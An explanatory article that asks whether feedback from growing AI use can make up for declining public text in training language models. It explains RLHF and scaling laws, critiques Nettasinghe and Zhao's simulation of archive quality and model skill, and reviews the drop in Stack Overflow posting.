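# Whether feedback from growing use can improve AI models while public text declines

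## How does a language model learn from text and from its users?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. The models learn from text that people have written, much of it on the public web, and from people's judgments of the answers a model gives. As more people use a model, these judgments can become more plentiful, but public text may become scarcer or worse. Someone who asks a model has less need to ask in a forum, where the exchange would have stayed online for later models to learn from. Whether more judgments can make up for less or poorer text depends on what each does in training.

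### Learning from text

Pretraining is the long first stage. The developer gathers a corpus, a body of text that for a large model often contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and feeds it to the model in segments. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely next time. The loss measures the remaining error. No one grades the predictions by hand. The model learns grammar, chemistry and Python because they all help it predict the next token.

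After this stage, a model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the remark that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a model that had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but the further training changed the text around it.

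Why the amount of text matters is easiest to see from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best known, the Chinchilla law, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) quotes a value of 0.28 for β from the original work. At that value, ten times as much text cuts the term containing D roughly in half.

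The Chinchilla law doesn't account for data quality, so Subramanyam and colleagues add a quality factor, Q, to its data term, which becomes $B/(D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma})$. Q is at most 1 and can simply be the share of uncorrupted tokens. Lowering the quality of a corpus then raises the loss just as shrinking the corpus would. When they added noise to translation data and web text to create seven levels of quality, the loss changed predictably with Q.

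Injected noise is a crude substitute for bad writing, and there is decent evidence against taking the formula too literally. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a scrape of the web, and compared the raw text with five filtered versions. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with about 330 million parameters or more did better on raw text, given enough passes over the data. Even documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random helped. The researchers acknowledge that false text resembling good text could be harmful. They found little of it, but their scrape ends before 2023, when chatbots had barely started to write for the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) takes a middle position, that filtering helps because it removes bad text at scale, while small hand-picked collections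 lack the diversity that pretraining needs. For a big model, then, obvious junk seems less worrying than plausible falsehoods or a shortage of new text.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a pretrained model so that it gives answers people are likely to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), describes what became the standard method. OpenAI used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and reused it for ChatGPT later that year. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers so that it would behave like an assistant.

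Then comes sampling. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so one prompt can yield several answers. Take a user who asks how to remove duplicates from a list in Python and keep the items in order. Answer A recommends `list(set(items))`. Answer B recommends `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. Both remove the duplicates, but a Python set keeps no order, so only B does the whole job. A labeler, someone whose work is to judge answers, reads both and records that B beats A. (InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at once, which is quicker: a ranking of nine contains 36 such pairs.)

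Nobody could afford a labeler for every answer in a training run, so the comparisons go into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, with a small new layer at the end that outputs a score. The scores r have to account for the labelers' choices through the formula

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

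where σ turns any number into a probability. Say the reward model starts out by giving A a score of 1.6 and B a score of 0.2. The formula then puts B's chance of winning at about 20%, although the labeler chose B, and the loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is 1.62. Training shifts the scores. With the two numbers swapped, B's chance is 80% and the loss is 0.22. Only the gap between the scores counts, so a high score does not certify anything. Lambert makes a related point about the data: the chosen answer is often merely better than the one beside it, and both can be wrong.

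Once the reward model is trained, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. A limited number of comparisons can therefore guide a lot of training.

It can also steer it badly. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores deserve the least trust on text unlike anything in that set. Unrestricted training tends to end up in exactly such text. So developers subtract a penalty for drift, and the model trains on

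$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability it gave before RLHF began. If training has made answer B four times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 1.4, and with λ set to 0.1 the deduction is 0.14. A larger λ keeps the model closer to where it started.

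Labelers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. But RLHF also made the model worse on several public tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this damage by mixing pretraining text back into the RLHF stage.

RLHF is now one of several training methods. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good answers and training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a passed test, replaces the human rating.

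### Where the judgments come from

For InstructGPT, users supplied most of the prompts, and about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI supplied the judgments. OpenAI chose the contractors with a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Doubling the traffic would have given OpenAI twice as many prompts to choose from, but it would still have had to pay for any additional judgments, which are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for comparisons at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks.

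Products now collect judgments from their users too. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and other services put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply. This is explicit feedback, a judgment the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from the user's behaviour, such as a complaint in the next message. Both can grow with query volume, the number of requests users send in a given period. Feedback that grows this way is demand-driven. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on this feedback or only uses it to compare models depends on the application.

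Feedback from users differs from feedback from professional labelers in who judges the answer, as well as in cost. Users judge answers to their own questions, while labelers have to guess what the user meant, a weakness that Ouyang and colleagues saw in their own set-up. Users also react to whatever model is in service, and developers generally find comparisons of a model's own recent answers more useful than comparisons of another model's. But users are not screened, follow no instructions and have no duty to check an answer before they react to it. Even InstructGPT's professional labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

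*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) adds that paid annotation often does not resemble real use. It also describes the loop that makes user feedback attractive, in which a better model draws more users and their reactions improve it further.

### From a query to an improvement

That loop depends on three steps, any of which can fail: a query has to lead to a reaction, the reaction has to provide a usable training label, and the label has to improve the model's skill, meaning how well it performs tasks.

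The Python user's request is a query. It has some value on its own, as OpenAI's 31,000 unlabelled prompts show, because it records what people want help with. But it doesn't show whether the answer was good, and a user who reads the answer and closes the window provides no further information.

Suppose instead that the user got answer A, tried it on the list 1, 2, 2, 3, saw 1, 2, 3 come back and typed "thanks". The thanks were sincere, but the test didn't reveal that A can change a list's order, because small whole numbers usually come out of a Python set in ascending order. If a developer uses the thanks to label A as good, the label is false. Training on it makes A more likely for the next user, whose list may hold customers in order of arrival, so the model gets worse despite having more queries and more feedback.

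Many reactions are harder to interpret than a thank-you. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) draws on senior software engineers' daily exchanges with a coding assistant. Some messages are blunt ("no, revert it"), but others only imply a verdict. An engineer who moves straight on to a new requirement has probably accepted the last result, while one who rephrases the same requirement has probably rejected it. Before such a message can serve as a label, a judge has to record whether it is positive or negative, how confident the judge is in that reading, and whether the engineer was being fair. Silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people copy good factual answers into their documents but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are. A missing reaction is therefore not evidence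 of a bad answer, and the reactions that do arrive over-represent some kinds of use.

Wrong labels do disproportionate harm. Subramanyam and colleagues derive that if 10% of yes-or-no labels flip at random, the dataset is only as useful as a clean one 64% of its size. Random errors tend to average out as the data grows. The Python user's error is systematic, because people who cannot see a fault in an answer will all tend to thank the model for it, so more users will repeat the same mistake.

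*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes an experiment in which learning from user reactions broke down. Small models handled simulated customer requests and trained each night on the attempts that a separate reader of the customers' reactions had marked as successes. In one setting, customers could not see whether the assistant had really done the task. The reader interpreted their words correctly, but 80% of what the model trained on was failures that customers had thanked it for. In a shopping task where the user could see the outcome, a more careful reader kept most runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Performance then declined because there were too few labels, although the labels remained accurate. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so the percentages will not carry over to a commercial assistant. A commercial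 assistant should still face the problem that a correctly interpreted reaction can produce a wrong label, because a reaction reflects only what the user knew.

### A weak claim and a strong one

A few years ago the Python question would probably have gone to Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Someone would likely have commented that answer A loses the order, and the thread would have stayed online with that correction, where any developer could train on it. The chat leaves at most a word of thanks on one company's servers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, measured a fall in posting on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. They described how asking a model displaces the kind of public writing that trained it, while any feedback the user gives remains private. People who ask a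 model instead of a forum therefore add to the supply of feedback but slow the growth of the archive, the shared public part of the corpus.

InstructGPT shows that feedback can improve some of a model's behaviour. A stronger claim, decoupling, is that feedback can replace a declining corpus, so that models keep improving even as public text gets worse. InstructGPT offers little support for this claim because it started from a model that had already learned from a vast corpus, and it needed pretraining text again during RLHF to keep some of its abilities. Its feedback also came from contractors rather than users. Evidence for decoupling would have to show that models become more skilled even when trained on poorer text, and that the improvement comes from users' feedback rather than from larger models or automatic checks.

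Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, state the strong claim mathematically. In one of their simulations, a model's skill rises while the quality of the archive falls. They conclude that shifting training toward human feedback once a model is skilled enough can prevent model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. Their equation for skill includes query volume directly but has no term for reactions or labels.

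## What does a mathematical model predict when feedback grows with demand?

Nettasinghe and Zhao, who presented their equations at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026, describe people, a language model and a shared archive with five numbers that change together. They ran nine scenarios, most of them for 1,000 time steps, which can be thought of as months. In one scenario, the model's skill rises while the archive gets worse. Whether this supports decoupling depends on how much of the result comes from the assumptions, and on whether the more skilled model also gives better answers.

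### Five quantities that change together

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value | Raised by | Lowered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | archive size, in items such as pages or papers | 100 | human writing, AI writing that moderators admit | deletion and obsolescence |
| q | archive quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | human writing | AI writing, ageing |
| θ | skill of the language model, from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | training on a large, good archive; feedback | retraining on a poor archive |
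| H | average human skill, on a scale up to 100 | 10 | study of the archive, AI answers | forgetting |
| Q | query volume | 50 | low human skill, hard tasks | old demand dying away |

The archive grows according to

$$\dot K = \alpha_H H + \alpha_A Q\,g(a) - \delta_K K$$

where the dot means "rate of change". The constants α_H and α_A set how much people and AI write. The gate g(a) is the share of AI text that editors, reviewers or other moderators let through, and it rises with a, the accuracy of the language model's answers. The last term removes 1% of the archive each month in the nine scenarios.

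Every new item also shifts the archive's average quality toward its own. Human writing has a quality of 0.95 and AI writing has quality a, which Nettasinghe and Zhao define as

$$a = \sigma(\theta)\,q$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that turned score gaps into probabilities in the reward model. The formula multiplies by q because many assistants look things up before they answer, so a skilled model reading a bad page will still give a bad answer.

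In the nine scenarios, θ can't exceed 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so even a perfectly trained language model writes text that is about 27% less accurate than the archive it draws on. AI writing can therefore only dilute the archive. Because the settings guarantee this, the dilution in the simulations is not a discovery.

### The equation for skill

In the paper, the equation for skill contains a function called RLHF(θ, Q), whose formula stands in a separate table. With that formula written in, the equation is

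$$\dot\theta = \eta_{\text{sup}}\big(\theta^*(K,q)-\theta\big) + \eta_{\text{RLHF}}\;s\;\big(\theta_{\max}-\theta\big), \qquad s=\frac{Q}{Q+Q_{\text{half}}}$$

The part with η_sup stands for training on the archive. It moves skill toward θ*, the level that an archive of this size and quality can support:

$$\theta^*(K,q) = \theta_{\max}\,\frac{\ln(1+K)}{\ln(1+K_{\max})}\;q$$

Enlarging the archive has diminishing returns, but improving its quality does not. At the usual setting of K_max = 10,000, growth from 100 items to 1,000 raises the target skill, θ*, by half, while a fall in quality from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts it in half. With η_sup at 0.05, training closes 5% of the gap between the model's skill and θ* each month. If the archive deteriorates until θ* is below the model's present skill, more training makes the model worse. A real developer could keep an older copy of the corpus or the older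 model, but the equation doesn't include either option.

The η_RLHF term represents feedback, which moves skill toward θ_max, the highest possible level. The fraction s is the share of the potential benefit that the current query volume delivers. With Q_half at 5,000, s is 1/6 at a volume of 1,000 queries, 1/2 at 5,000, and only 2/3 at 10,000. The developer can choose the rate η_RLHF, for example by investing more in this kind of training.

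So more queries always help, though less and less, whatever the reactions to them are worth.

### Why demand rises when people know less

Query volume follows

$$\dot Q = \xi_0\,(1+T)\,e^{-\kappa_H H} - \rho_Q Q$$

where T is the difficulty of people's tasks and κ_H sets how strongly skill reduces the need to ask. The idea is that people who know more ask less. With the settings in most of the scenarios, query volume heads for 2,200 × e^(−0.05H). That comes to about 1,330 queries at a human skill of 10 and about 180 at a skill of 50. It can't go beyond 2,200, so s never gets above 0.31.

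This fits a student with a textbook question better than a professional. *The Verification Horizon* involved senior engineers who were skilled at their work and still wrote to a coding assistant every day.

The equation also leaves out the quality of the answers. If people's own skill stays the same, they ask a bad language model as often as a good one, so the equation omits the loop in which a better model draws more users. Feedback grows instead because people become less skilled. These less skilled people are presumably the least able to notice a wrong answer, but H does not appear in the equation for skill, so their reactions teach the model as much as an expert's would.

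### Two runs that differ in one number

In the scenario that Nettasinghe and Zhao call healthy growth, the human contribution rate α_H is ten times the AI rate α_A, and people learn mainly from the archive. In scenario (f), their worst case, the AI rate is ten times the human rate, and the learning rate from AI answers (0.05) exceeds the rate from study (0.03). The feedback rate η_RLHF stays at 0.03. The archive's quality falls, the language model trains on it and loses skill, people learn less from both, and their growing need for help brings in more AI text.

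Scenario (h) has the same settings except that η_RLHF is 0.5. The model's skill now climbs while archive quality drifts down and human skill levels off. Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that once a model is good enough, developers can treat the archive as scaffolding rather than as the foundation. Their simulation differs slightly from that condition because it applies the high rate from the first month, when θ is only 0.3.

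The comparison isolates the effect of the feedback rate, not demand. Demand is also high in (f), but the model still deteriorates there.

Stricter moderation also appears to prevent the collapse. In scenario (g), moderators require an accuracy of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and there is no collapse even though η_RLHF is still 0.03. However, (g) also has five times the human contribution rate of (f) and a lower AI rate, so the result can't be attributed to moderation alone.

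The "inverted learning" in these scenarios is also odd. Human skill follows

$$\dot H = \beta_K(H_{\max}-H) + \beta_A\,a\,\frac{Q}{Q+Q_{\text{sat}}} - \gamma_H H$$

where H_max is the skill that the archive can support. With β_A at 0.05, AI answers can never add more than about half a point to a scale of 100. Practically all the harm to people comes from lowering β_K, the rate of learning by study, from 0.05 to 0.03, and Nettasinghe and Zhao lower it by hand. Better AI answers never discourage study. In the economic model of *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by contrast, they do: AI advice replaces the effort through which people add to common knowledge, and sufficiently accurate advice can tip a society into losing that knowledge. On that account a more accurate assistant is part of the danger.

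### When skill swings with demand

High feedback can also make the system unstable. Scenario (i) keeps η_RLHF at 0.5 but sets Q_half to 100 instead of 5,000, so a modest rise in queries brings most of the possible gain. A one-point drop in human skill multiplies new queries by about 2.5, compared with 1.05 in the other scenarios. The gate is also soft enough to admit over a third of AI text, however inaccurate it is.

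The result is a cycle in which a small dip in human skill sets off a surge of queries. The surge raises the language model's skill through feedback, but it also adds AI answers to the archive, which lowers the archive's quality. After a short delay, human skill declines further. Nettasinghe and Zhao describe repeated booms and busts, in which swings in demand drive swings in archive quality.

Scenario (i) differs from (h) in eight settings, including a task difficulty of 10,000 instead of 10, so comparing them doesn't show that strong feedback causes oscillation. Scenario (i) does show that a model which learns mostly from current demand gets better and worse as that demand rises and falls.

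### Where skill comes to rest

The difference between (f) and (h) doesn't need a simulation. Suppose the archive and the query volume hold still for a while. Skill stops changing when the two parts of its equation cancel:

$$\eta_{\text{sup}}(\theta^*-\theta) + \eta_{\text{RLHF}}\,s\,(\theta_{\max}-\theta) = 0$$

Collecting the terms with θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\eta_{\text{sup}}\,\theta^* + \eta_{\text{RLHF}}\,s\,\theta_{\max}}{\eta_{\text{sup}} + \eta_{\text{RLHF}}\,s}$$

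This is a weighted average of what the archive supports and the maximum. The weights are the speeds of the two kinds of training.

One example has a poor archive with θ* = 0.2, a query volume of 1,000 (so s = 1/6), η_sup = 0.05 and θ_max = 1. At a low feedback rate of 0.03, the weight on θ_max is 0.03 × 1/6 = 0.005, a tenth of the archive's weight, and skill settles at 0.015/0.055, or about 0.27. At a high rate of 0.5, the weight on θ_max is about 0.083, more than the archive's, and skill settles at about 0.70.

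In this model, growing demand alone has a limited effect on skill. If the feedback rate stays at 0.03 while the number of queries grows without limit, s approaches 1 and skill settles at 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. At the high feedback rate, skill reaches 0.70 with only 1,000 queries and 0.79 with 2,000. Under these equations, a developer could offset a worsening archive better by learning more from each query than by waiting for more queries.

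Skill also still depends partly on the archive. In the example with the high rate, the archive has three eighths of the weight, so skill would drop from 0.70 to about 0.63 if θ* fell from 0.2 to zero.

### Skill is not accuracy

However, the accuracy of the answers users receive is σ(θ) times q, so it depends on archive quality, q, as well as the language model's skill, θ. Raising θ from 0.27 to 0.70 moves σ(θ) from 0.57 to 0.67, which alone would improve accuracy by 18%. If q meanwhile falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which alone would reduce accuracy by two fifths, the combined effect is that accuracy falls from 0.28 to 0.20 even though the model has become much more skilled.

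In the full system it is worse still, because quality falls much further than 0.3. The levels at which all five quantities stop changing follow from the published equations and settings, although Nettasinghe and Zhao don't list them:

| | Start | Scenario (f), feedback rate 0.03 | Scenario (h), feedback rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill θ | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Archive quality q | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
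| Answer accuracy a | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Human skill H | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Query volume Q | 50 | about 1,570 | about 1,280 |

Strong feedback improves more than the skill score. A better language model dilutes the archive slightly less, and both accuracy and human skill end up higher in (h) than in (f). But accuracy in (h) still ends at about a quarter of its starting level. Nettasinghe and Zhao title this scenario "Quality dilutes but model improves", which is correct for θ but would mislead anyone who took "improves" to mean better answers.

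How serious this is depends on how well the product σ(θ)·q describes a model's accuracy. The formula makes accuracy fall in exact proportion to q at every level of skill. That seems about right for some tasks. For example, an assistant that looks up the current dose of a drug in a corrupted guideline will probably repeat the error. But the formula looks far too pessimistic for tasks such as writing a sorting function or proving a theorem, where a model needs little from the archive at the moment it answers. A skilled model might also recognise a bad page and discount it. Nettasinghe and Zhao built the parts of their system to be replaceable, so someone could try a formula in which accuracy falls less steeply with q. With the present formula, the equations predict that skill decouples from the archive but accuracy does not.

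### What feedback pulls toward

Scenario (h) depends most on the assumption behind θ_max in the feedback term, which is that user feedback always moves the language model toward the best possible performance, whatever users know. Under this equation, the Python user who said "thanks" for code that scrambles a list would still have moved the model closer to that maximum.

Suppose instead that users can tell better answers from worse ones only up to a skill of 0.4, and that above this level they all look equally good. (The figure is purely illustrative, and Nettasinghe and Zhao have no such ceiling.) Feedback then pulls toward 0.4, and the resting point at the high feedback rate becomes

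$$\theta = \frac{0.05\times 0.2 + 0.083\times 0.4}{0.05+0.083} \approx 0.33$$

The resulting skill is not far above the 0.27 of the low-feedback case. Most of the gain from feedback is lost, although demand and the feedback rate are the same as before. Unlimited feedback would raise skill to 0.4 at most.

The ceiling can even make the model worse. If the archive were good enough to support a skill of 0.6, the same feedback would lower the model's skill to about 0.48. This version is probably too harsh, since users who can't tell two good answers apart don't necessarily prefer the worse one. It applies where they do, as when they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. People can also often recognise a good answer they could not have written, so the ceiling may be well above users' own skill, but its height has to be measured.

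*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) gives formal support for the idea that user feedback changes what a model is optimised for. It analyses a generator that repeatedly retrains on its own outputs, keeping those that people pick. If the generator trains only on these, the expected reward, meaning how much people like the outputs, rises to its maximum, and the variation in reward vanishes. The proof does not address correctness. The generator ends up producing what its users like best, which is the best answer only if users can recognise it.

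Another formal model does include users' ability to judge. Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, follow rival answers to one new question as they spread between the web, a search engine, training data and a language model. They call it the RGB model because each answer has a colour: blue and green answers are good, red ones are bad. Likes and dislikes from users feed back into the language model, and in the scenario meant to represent present conditions, 4% of queries produce such feedback. The chance that a reaction strengthens an answer of colour c is

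$$r_c = \frac{q_c + C}{\sum_i (q_i + C)}$$

where q_c is the answer's true quality, which nobody in the system knows, and C measures how poorly users discriminate. The three qualities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With C at 0.1, the value for user feedback, users are three times as likely to strengthen the best answer as the bad one. With C at 1 the ratio is only about 1.4, and with a very large C it approaches 1, so that likes carry no information about quality at all. More feedback from such users would simply repeat whatever the language model already tends to answer. Also, a like can only strengthen an answer that the system has already given.

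In Garetto and colleagues' model, moderate use of AI by careful people leaves fewer irrelevant answers in circulation than no AI at all. In their scenario of heavy reliance, there are roughly ten times as many. That scenario combines several changes, including more AI queries, more reuse of the answers online and less care in choosing what to reuse, so it does not isolate the effect of feedback. They also decline to fit their parameters to data, which they think "makes little sense" when companies keep the relevant rates secret and behaviour changes within months. They consider only comparisons between settings meaningful, and the same caution would be appropriate for Nettasinghe and Zhao's skill equation.

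*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human cognition, data quality and model capability in three equations, none of which makes capability grow with use. Capability grows with good data and shrinks with synthetic data, and a constant represents outside improvements such as better architectures. As people hand more of their thinking to AI, the levels at which all three quantities settle fall. Wu and colleagues describe their equations as conceptual and not quantitatively validated, so this result is not evidence against decoupling. But it does show that skill rises in scenario (h) because Nettasinghe and Zhao included a term that raises skill with demand and gave it a large coefficient.

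### Can the case studies justify a large coefficient?

Nettasinghe and Zhao apply their equations to medical research, using the PubMed index of biomedical papers, and to open-source software. Several of the values they chose have a reasonable basis. For example, PubMed grew by about 0.37% a month, and an analysis of writing style suggested that authors had used language models for 13.5% of submissions in 2024. Nettasinghe and Zhao use that share to divide the growth between people and AI.

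The feedback rate has a much weaker basis. The paper sets η_RLHF to 0.30 because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by more than 30 percentage points on medical questions. But a percentage-point gain between two products is not a monthly rate of learning. GPT-4 was also a new and reportedly much larger model, trained on more data, so the gain can't measure how feedback affected GPT-3.5 after its release.

The 30-point difference comes from *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), which also contains evidence that RLHF did not produce it. The researchers, from Microsoft and OpenAI, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. On one set, GPT-4 scored 86.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.6%. They also tested GPT-4 as it was before RLHF, and that version did 3 to 5% better than the released one across the medical tests. On the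 second step of the exam, with no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 90.6% against 84.8%. Judged by this comparison alone, η_RLHF would be negative for medical knowledge.

OpenAI's own tests were closer to neutral. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. The law-school admission test score rose by 5 points, and the SAT mathematics score fell by 5. Multiple-choice exams may understate the benefit of RLHF, since they need little of the instruction-following it teaches. Both comparisons concern a 2023 model and one developer's training recipe, so they don't settle what feedback can do, but they do rule out using the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to measure its effect.

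The value of η_RLHF hardly matters in the medical simulation, for a reason that has more to do with the equations than with medicine. The gate admits almost no AI text, because moderators demand an accuracy of 0.90 and the accuracy formula always gives less than 0.73. The archive therefore stays good, and people become highly skilled. Skilled people ask little, so query volume settles at around 20, while Q_half is 8,000, which keeps s below 0.003. Setting η_RLHF to zero would change the final skill by less than 0.01.

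The software case also ends with queries far below Q_half, at about 13 against 5,000. Nettasinghe and Zhao use a feedback rate of 0.25 for this case without deriving it. In both simulations, high skill comes from the archive. Feedback has a large effect only when people have lost much of their own skill or never gained it, as in scenario (h), and neither case study meets that condition.

### What the Wikipedia data can test

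In their third application, Nettasinghe and Zhao used measured monthly data from English Wikipedia to estimate the three constants in the equation for archive size. The data cover two 33-month periods, one before and one after the release of ChatGPT. New pages represent growth, editors with at least five edits in a month represent human skill, and page views represent query volume.

After ChatGPT's release, the estimate for α_H fell from 0.70 to 0.22 and the one for α_A rose from almost zero to 0.96, meaning that the creation of new Wikipedia pages came to track page views more and the number of active editors less. The paper interprets this as AI partly replacing human contributions. This is possible, but nobody examined whether any of the new pages were AI text. Page views are also a doubtful proxy for questions to a chatbot, since someone who asks ChatGPT may not visit Wikipedia at all.

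The fit does not test the feedback term. Nettasinghe and Zhao fixed η_RLHF at 0.05 in advance, along with the other constants for skill and quality, and had no data on any language model's skill. When they halved Q_half as a check, which makes feedback much more responsive to demand, the estimates barely changed. That is reassuring for the estimates of archive growth, but it also means that Wikipedia's page counts would look about the same whether feedback worked well or badly.

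Nettasinghe and Zhao describe their system as deliberately minimal. It uses averages in place of individual users and items, and leaves out strategic behaviour and platform incentives. They accept that other formulas or settings could move the boundaries between growth and collapse, and that more than one set of parameter values may fit the case-study data. They call the Wikipedia fit a proof of concept and say it does not validate the whole system or test causation. Estimating η_RLHF would require repeated measurements of a model's skill and the amount of user feedback it had trained on, while its corpus stayed the same.

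## Is public text getting worse, and does training on it harm models?

In Nettasinghe and Zhao's worst case, people write less, AI writes more and the archive deteriorates, all in the same run. On the real web, any of these can happen without the others. A forum may lose most of its questions but keep the best ones, and a page tidied up with AI may be clearer than before. Researchers have measured the loss of text well and the spread of machine text roughly, but they have barely measured changes in quality.

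### Stack Overflow has almost stopped growing

Programmers asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, the German IT site KIberblick reported in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). That was down from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and from a record 207,169 in March 2014. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives yearly totals of 1.34 million questions in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025.

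Both outlets used the same public database, but their figures for single months differ. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions and KIberblick reports 1,705. The database leaves out deleted questions, which would explain a count that fell between two queries but not one that rose, so any one month's figure is only approximate. This hardly matters for a fall of 99%, and the deletions probably make the fall look smaller than it was, because older questions have had more time to be deleted.

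The roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers that had accumulated are still online. In the mathematical model's terms, K has nearly stopped growing but has not shrunk.

It is harder to tell how much of this ChatGPT caused, because the decline began years earlier. Weekly posts (questions and answers) had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. The other two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, most of whose users had no official access to ChatGPT.

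In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. After adjusting for changes on comparison forums, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT reduced posting by 25% by the end of that period and by 15% on average across it. They consider 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison forums too.

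Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, dispute estimates of this kind. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on topics such as law or personal finance, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when it could have had no effect. Many of these runs produced estimates as large as the published ones, because posting trends differ between groups of communities anyway. They also object that the Stack Overflow study, which compares the site with other websites, cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow.

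Ordinary decline is a fair objection to the 25% figure, but it doesn't explain the later fall well. Six years of it roughly halved the number of posts, whereas questions fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025. AI is very likely the main cause of that fall, although the 2024 estimate covers only its start.

The Reddit result doesn't contradict it either. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a marked fall in questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit, even in communities about overlapping topics. People seem to go to Reddit partly to interact with other people. Also, the main comparison by Ibrahim and Zaki ends in May 2023, when chatbots gave much worse advice than they do now.

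The evidence on Wikipedia is more limited. PPC Land reports that human visits fell by 8% over a year while automated crawlers pushed total visits up, but this figure covers readers, not editors. In their survey of earlier work, Ibrahim and Zaki describe the measured effects on contributions as "bounded". Nettasinghe and Zhao's page counts also can't establish whether Wikipedia is declining.

For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Experienced editors took on a wider range of work with AI, and their edits were well received. Newcomers could produce text easily but had not yet learned to judge whether it met Wikipedia's rules, and other editors often rejected it. If this is common, which 16 interviews can't establish, Wikipedia could face a slower problem, keeping up its output for years while training fewer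 of the editors it will later need.

### How much of the web has AI written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, going back to 2019, and ran them through detectors, which are programs that look for wording typical of language models.

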